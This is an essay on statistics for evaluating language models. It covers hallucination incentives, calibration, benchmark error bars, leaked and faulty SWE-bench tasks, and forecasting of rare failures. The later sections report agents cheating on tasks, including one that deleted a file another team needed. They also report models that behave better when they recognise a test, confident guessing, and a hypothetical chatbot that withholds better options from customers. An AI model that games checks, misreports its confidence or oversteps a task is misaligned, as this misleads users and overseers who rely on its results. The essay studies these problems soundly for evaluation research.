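Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to stop models from guessing when they are unsure because of how researchers grade them. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, which is more than a model gets for admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and only WildBench could give partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

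"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3 guessed when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

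p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75 per cent means a penalty of 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and one with an 80 per cent chance is worth 0.2.

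Stating the threshold matters because developers may reasonably disagree about how bad a wrong answer is. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, the size of the penalty determines whether a model that answers less often scores higher than one that answers more often. One model can do best at every threshold if the instructions include the penalty, because it can adjust when it answers.

The arithmetic is sound, and a scoring rule is easy to change, but it is less certain that benchmark grading is the main reason models guess. Kalai and colleagues support this claim with a mathematical argument and a review of benchmarks, but not with an experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect. Raters who prefer confident answers could also lead models to guess.

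### Training a model to report its confidence

Wu and colleagues tested the remedy by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Each prompt gave a randomly chosen threshold, which set the penalty for wrong answers. This failed in preliminary experiments, which illustrates that a scoring rule can make the right behaviour optimal without ensuring that training produces it. The model refused to answer about as often whatever the threshold was, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

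They then had the model write a confidence p with each answer, and left it to software to withhold answers with p below t. To get a single reward, they rescaled the payments to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. With y again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

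(2y − 1)p + (p − p²) = y − (p − y)²

The first part on the left comes from thresholds below p, where the software gives the answer, and the second comes from thresholds above p, where it abstains. The result is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. Rewarding good decisions at every threshold is therefore the same as using a proper scoring rule.

They also tested a critic, a second network that reinforcement learning uses to predict the reward a response will earn. The critic learns by minimising squared error, so its predictions can serve as confidence scores.

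| Training | Accuracy, hard maths | Calibration error, hard maths | Calibration error, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29% | 0.632 | 0.821 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.560 | not reported |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 40% | 0.177 | 0.459 |
| Critic's prediction | 39% | 0.061 | 0.665 |

On mathematics, the gain in calibration was large and came with no loss of accuracy, though the test had only 100 problems. The right-or-wrong reward did not make calibration worse, although a simple version of Kalai and colleagues' argument might suggest that it would. Calibration error fell by 7 points while accuracy rose by 7, as would happen if the model kept reporting about 92 per cent confidence and solved more problems.

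The factual questions are a harder test, because the training included only mathematics. The Brier penalty nearly halved the original model's calibration error, so some of the improvement carried over. But the trained model answered only 6 per cent of these questions correctly, and its calibration error of 0.459 suggests that it still reported a confidence of around 50 per cent on average. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable skill and accurately report that the model's is on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Gemini was one of the worst-calibrated large models they tested. The critic did best on mathematics but carried over less well to the factual questions.

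Developers can also correct a model's confidence without retraining it. Platt scaling, a standard statistical method, uses marked answers to fit two numbers, w and b, then changes the log-odds of each stated confidence from L to wL + b. If w is 0.5 and b is −0.5, a stated confidence of 95 per cent becomes 73 per cent. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this method to ordinary language. Their software estimates how confident a response sounds, corrects the estimate, and has a language model rewrite the response with a phrase such as "probably" that matches the corrected figure. Across five open models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58 per cent on the kinds of question used for fitting. Language models rated how confident each phrase sounds, so human readers may interpret the rewritten answers differently.

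### How often leading models guess

The best current evidence on guessing comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports rates of 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026. In November, the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm covered that model's release in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

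Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even if a model missed only 900 questions, the margin of error on its rate would be about 3 points. Training on leaked questions probably doesn't explain them either, because 86 models had almost the same net scores on the public questions as on the private ones.

The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, or a confidence threshold of 50 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it answered about 59 per cent of questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced, scored 46 with 68 per cent correct, so it answered about 22 per cent wrongly and had a hallucination rate of roughly 69 per cent. Gemini ranks higher on the net score,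 but Claude would rank higher if wrong answers carried no penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |

The last row slightly disadvantages Claude, which might have declined more questions if the instructions had included a penalty of 3. It is still a reasonable guide for someone who uses both models without adjusting them and considers a wrong answer three times as harmful as a right one is helpful.

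Net scores have improved quickly. In the benchmark's first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so easier questions do not explain the rise.

Some leaderboards now reward restraint, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on these questions at 10 per cent of the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucination at 5 per cent. For a model with 60 per cent accuracy and a 20 per cent hallucination rate, one more guess raises the combined score only if its chance of being right exceeds 62.5 per cent. This threshold changes with the model's other results, so developers cannot take a single figure from the index and state it in a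 prompt.

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model is knowledgeable or well calibrated. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost everything it could not answer. The rate depends on how confident a model must be before it answers, even when its knowledge and calibration stay the same. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 90 per cent confidence on half of 100 questions and 30 per cent on the rest. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100 per cent. If it answers only when its confidence is above 50 per cent, it gets 45 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 50, and its rate is 5 out of the 55 it did not get right, or 9 per cent.

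### Other populations, and honesty

A model's calibration on one set of questions, like a conformal threshold, may not carry over to another. The model that Wu and colleagues trained was fairly well calibrated on mathematics but badly on obscure facts. Like average coverage, average calibration can also hide differences between groups of users. If a chatbot always reports 80 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Swahili, it is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two but overconfident in Swahili.

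A calibrated model can still be dishonest. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends the shop's own brand and never mentions a cheaper product that would suit the customer better. It states each claim about the brand with 95 per cent confidence, and 95 per cent of those claims are true. A calibration test would find no problem, because it scores only the claims a model makes. Conversely, someone who sincerely overestimates how much they know is honest but poorly calibrated.

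The other obstacle is that a calibration test needs the right answers, so it can't be applied directly where overseers can't judge a model's work. For researchers who worry about such cases, good calibration on questions with known answers is useful evidence only if it carries over to questions without them.

### Explaining the differences between laboratories

The lower bound for base models is a poor explanation for the gap between 4 and 59 per cent, since the large companies all train on much of the same public web. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* also reported that Google's hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of facts that appear only once on the web can hardly have changed that much between versions. Post-training or a product decision is a more likely cause.

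Under Kalai and colleagues' theory, the difference would come from the rewards used in post-training. Alternatively, the models may judge their own answers equally well, but the companies may have set different cut-offs for when to give one. A company that sells a research assistant might want a best guess in cases where a company that sells a search engine would prefer no answer.

Testers could start to separate these explanations by asking each model the same questions with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers, and asking for its confidence each time. If GPT-6.2 Astra guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon when the penalty was 3, and its confidence was just as informative, the gap would mostly reflect a default setting. If it kept guessing, its post-training probably left it without a usable signal for when to stop guessing, which right-or-wrong rewards might cause.

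A training experiment would provide stronger evidence. Developers of an open model could randomly assign copies of the same base model to be trained with either right-or-wrong rewards or rewards that include a stated penalty for wrong answers, keeping everything else the same. If the first group then guessed on 50 per cent of the questions it could not answer and the second on 10 per cent, grading alone could produce a gap like the one between OpenAI and Google. To show that grading did produce that gap, the companies would have to disclose how their own training rewarded "I don't know", and the models from companies that rewarded it least would have to guess most. Even then, a company may have picked its rewards because it wanted a chatbot that always answers, in which case the grading and the product choice are the same decision.

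## Whether error bars address the errors that matter

AA-Omniscience has thousands of questions, so chance explains little of the gap between hallucination rates of 4 and 59 per cent. Many other tests are much smaller, and companies often compare scores only a point or two apart. Recht thinks error bars on such scores measure the less important kind of error. Recent evaluations support him a good deal, though they also show where statistical methods can reveal things he would want to know.

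### Standard errors, clusters and pairs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. The estimand is the score that the model would get on the whole set. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

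Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so each extra question adds less information than a question about a new passage would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

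In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of drawing many problems from few templates on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its school maths templates into many similar problems. When a test took 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but the simple 95 per cent interval hardly changed in width and contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the design-effect formula the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

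Clustered methods need a fair number of groups. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from only two code repositories, intervals based on resampling the repositories had 53 per cent coverage instead of 95. Coverage returned to about 95 per cent when Qiu estimated the correlation from earlier models' results and widened the simple interval to match. Qiu checked these predictions on results not used in the estimate, which is the kind of evidence Recht asks for.

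Miller's most useful advice is to compare models question by question. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and score 80 and 78 per cent. If an analyst treats the scores as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be chance. But suppose the models disagree on only 60 questions, of which the first gets 40 right and the second 20. The questions on which they agree favour neither model. The paired comparison has a standard error of 0.8 points, which makes the 2-point difference fairly clear. It requires no new data, since the developer already has both sets of answers.

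The same formulas show in advance whether a test is large enough to detect a given difference between two models. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five, with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect only differences of at least 13 points, or 7.5 points if each model answers every question ten times.

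### Twelve right out of fifteen

If a model solves 12 of the 15 problems in a mathematics competition, its score is 80 per cent with a standard error of about 10 points. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from 60 per cent to slightly over 100, an impossible score. If the model solves all 15, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to solve any further problem.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. In their simulations, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Clustered standard errors also failed on small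 tests.

They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error calculated separately for each. The Bayesian interval is found by assuming that all accuracies from 0 to 100 per cent are equally likely, then updating on the results.

| Problems solved | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
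|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 60% to just over 100% | 55% to 93% | 54% to 93% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% | 79% to 99.8% |

For a single exam, Recht could fairly reply that 15 problems are obviously too few, and that we would learn more from reading the answers than from any of these intervals. But companies put such scores side by side in charts, and readers draw conclusions from the gaps. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that when AI companies draw error bars, they mostly draw one standard error on each side. For a large test, such a bar has about a 68 per cent chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16 per cent of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

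### Ability and difficulty

A standard error takes no account of which questions a model got right. Item response models, which come from educational testing, give each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In the simplest version,

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of one of the two responses. Because it separates ability from difficulty, an analyst can compare models that answered different questions, provided other results link the two sets of questions. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a number for how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. If that number is negative, stronger models fail the question more often than weaker ones, and the answer key is worth checking.

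Government guidance has moved in this direction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, recommends generalised linear mixed models, a related family that estimates how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Inspect, the open-source testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, has a built-in function that Miller says calculates the basic standard error correctly.

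NIST also wants evaluators to say which quantity they are estimating. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency thinks common practice confuses different measures of performance. For example, accuracy on a benchmark's own questions differs from accuracy on all questions of that kind, and the two need different error bars. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across them, and the model answers each one ten times. The standard error for accuracy on those 100 questions is about 1.3 points, which reflects only the randomness of the model's answers. For accuracy on all questions of that kind, it is about 3.2 points, because a different 100 might have been easier or harder.

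### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which the project's tests then check. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after experts had removed faulty tasks from the original. Developers adopted it as a standard measure of progress, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), is the best single piece of evidence for Recht's view.

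OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description, so it rejected correct fixes that used another name. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The second problem was leakage, since the tasks come from public code that companies use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that appeared in a later version of the software but not in the task description.

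These errors were large compared with sampling error. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the 95 per cent margin of error on a score of 80.9 is about 3.4 points. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 per cent. The 31 suspicious successes are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise. Adding more tasks from the same projects would have narrowed the error bar without fixing either problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

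A test that rejects correct fixes lowers every model's score, so it may leave the ranking intact, but a leaked answer helps only the models that remember it. Item response models could have exposed some of these problems. If a model has a 2 per cent chance on each of 82 tasks, it should pass one or two, so 31 passes would be a clear warning. But analysts estimate difficulty from other models' results, and if all the models had memorised the same fixes, the tasks would look easy. Engineers had to read the code to find out what was wrong.

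The audit could still have benefited from sampling theory. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is a good way to find faulty tests but reveals little about the other 362 tasks. A random sample of those would have helped estimate how common milder flaws were.

### Two votes

Arena, the site where users vote between anonymous models' answers, has a different weakness. It ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two votes, or about 0.003 per cent, from one set of the site's historical data was enough to change the model in first place.

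Huang and colleagues use calculus to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, because trying every possible pair of votes would take too long. They then remove the most influential votes and fit the scores again. If the order changes, the ranking is certainly fragile, because they have recalculated it exactly. If the order doesn't change, removing a better-chosen set of votes might still have changed it. The check takes less than three minutes for 50,000 votes on a personal computer.

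A lead that depends on two votes is well within sampling error, so an ordinary confidence interval would also have included a tie. The method is more useful when there are many votes. Suppose one model wins 50.2 per cent of a million votes against another. Its lead is four standard errors, which is statistically significant, yet removing 0.4 per cent of the votes would erase it. If that share came from a company's own staff, the ranking would be wrong, and collecting another million votes the same way would not correct it.

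Statisticians have built a tool for measuring exposure to systematic error, and Recht gives them little credit for this in his argument. The tool also identifies the votes that most affect the ranking, so that someone can read them. Huang and colleagues found that the ranking from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert raters and carefully written prompts, was notably more robust than Arena's. They attribute this to the quality of the data, which fits Recht's priorities fairly well.

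### One try or sixteen

A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

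The researchers drew six answers per task and calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be right. A model that gets five of the six right has a single-try score of 83 per cent. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out its one wrong answer, so its consistency score is 33 per cent.

The gap between a model's single-try score and its score for getting all 16 tries right depends on how its errors are spread across tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.3 per cent on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 tries right about 65 per cent of the time (0.973¹⁶). It did so 87 per cent of the time, because many of its errors fell repeatedly on the same few tasks. Nobody could have calculated the 87 per cent from the single-try score alone, however narrow its error bar.

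Someone who asks one question cares about the single-try score, while a company that runs the same step thousands of times a day cares about consistency. The choice of measure can greatly change how models compare. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the single-try score and by 29.4 points on consistency. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers urged NIST, which was drafting voluntary practices for benchmark tests, to consider their findings on agent reliability.

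Neither figure estimates how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The human comparison is also weaker than the title suggests. Individual people were right on 91 per cent of the original tasks in each family, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to repeat a task.

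The results also complicate the use of item response models, because a single difficulty scale for people and models would be badly misspecified. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models struggled with counting objects, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64).

### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

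The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model faces 25 scenarios, with five runs of every variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

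Without the individual results, a reader can still work out how large the standard errors could be. If the scenarios are a sample of possible tasks, a model's cheating rate is least certain when the model always cheats in some scenarios and never in others. For a rate p, the standard error is then about √(p(1 − p)/25). The table assumes that the two models' results are unrelated.

| Models | Cheating rates | Gap | Standard error of the gap, at most |
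|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8% and 62.8% | 62.0 points | 9.8 points |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | 10.6 points | 9.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.3 points | 2.7 points |

The first gap needs no error bar, because it is more than six standard errors even in the worst case. The second needs one because the averages alone do not show whether Neon cheats less, though a paired comparison by scenario might well show that it does. The third gap means very little, since in 1,000 runs it would amount to 8 cheating runs against 11.

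Low rates are also sensitive to mistakes in detecting cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and builds tasks with planted shortcuts so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Cheating that doesn't use a planted shortcut is hard to find. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that the best model scored 64.88 out of 100 at locating cheats on HackBench, a test from Meta. The typical record in the test has 264 commands, one of which is the cheat, and the score accounts for both missed cheats and false alarms.

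Suppose a judge misses 30 per cent of cheating and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest runs. It would report a rate of 1 per cent for a model that never cheats, so it couldn't distinguish Astra from Sol however many runs it judged. Gemini 3.8 Flash's reported rate of 62.8 per cent would correspond to a true rate of about 90 per cent, still far worse than either. Distinguishing models with similar rates therefore requires better detection as well as more runs.

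The rates may not carry over to real work, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Vaid found that agents may copy cheating they see in other agents. NIST warns that cheating on agent benchmarks may become a larger threat as models improve, because it can inflate scores on tests unrelated to honesty.

### Failures too rare to see

Developers most want to rule out failures they have never observed. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is close to 3/n for large n.

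| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible rate | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The limit is worse if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs, none of which failed, consist of 100 repeats of each of 30 scenarios, and a model either always fails in a scenario or never does. The tester has seen only 30 independent cases, and the highest failure rate compatible with the data is about 9.5 per cent of scenarios. The tester can't estimate the correlation between runs either, because every result is the same.

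A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by calculating this chance, called the elicitation probability, often directly from the model's token probabilities. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

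The forecast uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample and which engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

In the range where the most dangerous prompts score, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

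Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst one in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst one in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. A straight-line extrapolation assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. A developer who had never seen a failure could expect some users to find one within a few dozen tries.

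They tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A factor of ten is crude, but 900 runs without a failure give only an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it.

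The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts users will send. This was true in the experiments because a language model wrote all the prompts for a given substance from the same instructions. The results therefore show that the forecasts can stay accurate when the scale changes, but not whether they can stay accurate against real attackers, who learn from failed attempts and invent new ones. The fit also relies on only ten points, and outsiders usually can't see the token probabilities of a closed model.

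### Forecasts and later counts

A developer could measure how much of the error is systematic by publishing forecasts before a release and checking them afterwards. This would require monitoring the AI system in use, and NIST published a report in March 2026 on the difficulties of such monitoring.

Suppose a company forecasts 40 rates for a new model, such as how often it cheats on coding tasks or refuses harmless questions in Swahili, each with a 95 per cent interval. Three months later, outside reviewers measure the same rates in random samples of real use. If the standard errors are 1.5 points for the forecasts and 1 point for the later measurements, sampling error alone would produce a typical difference of √(1.5² + 1²), or 1.8 points. If the typical difference turned out to be 6 points, the systematic part of it would be √(6² − 1.8²), or about 5.7 points. Recht would then be right about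 that product, and larger tests would have been a waste of money. If the typical difference were close to 2 points, sampling error would explain most of it, and the company should pay for more test questions.

For rare failures, the company would publish an expected count, such as 100 dangerous answers in ten million uses, with a range. Reviewers can't read ten million answers, and software that searches them will miss some of the dangerous ones. Reviewers could estimate how many it misses by planting known examples in the records. If the search finds 80 of 100 planted failures and 40 real ones, the true number of real failures is probably about 50. Planted examples may be easier to find than real ones, so reviewers would need to check this estimate against a smaller set of answers that people had read in full.

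Several companies could randomly assign their models to two groups, paying for more test cases in one and for experts to look for faulty tasks, leaked answers and unrealistic prompts in the other. Comparing the two groups' forecasts would show which kind of spending improves them more. The companies should also record whether the ranking of their models stayed the same after release, as it largely did when Recht and his colleagues collected new ImageNet pictures. A stable ranking would be enough for a customer choosing between two chatbots, but a developer deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release needs the failure rate itself, because a model can still rank first while failing ten times as often as the test predicted.
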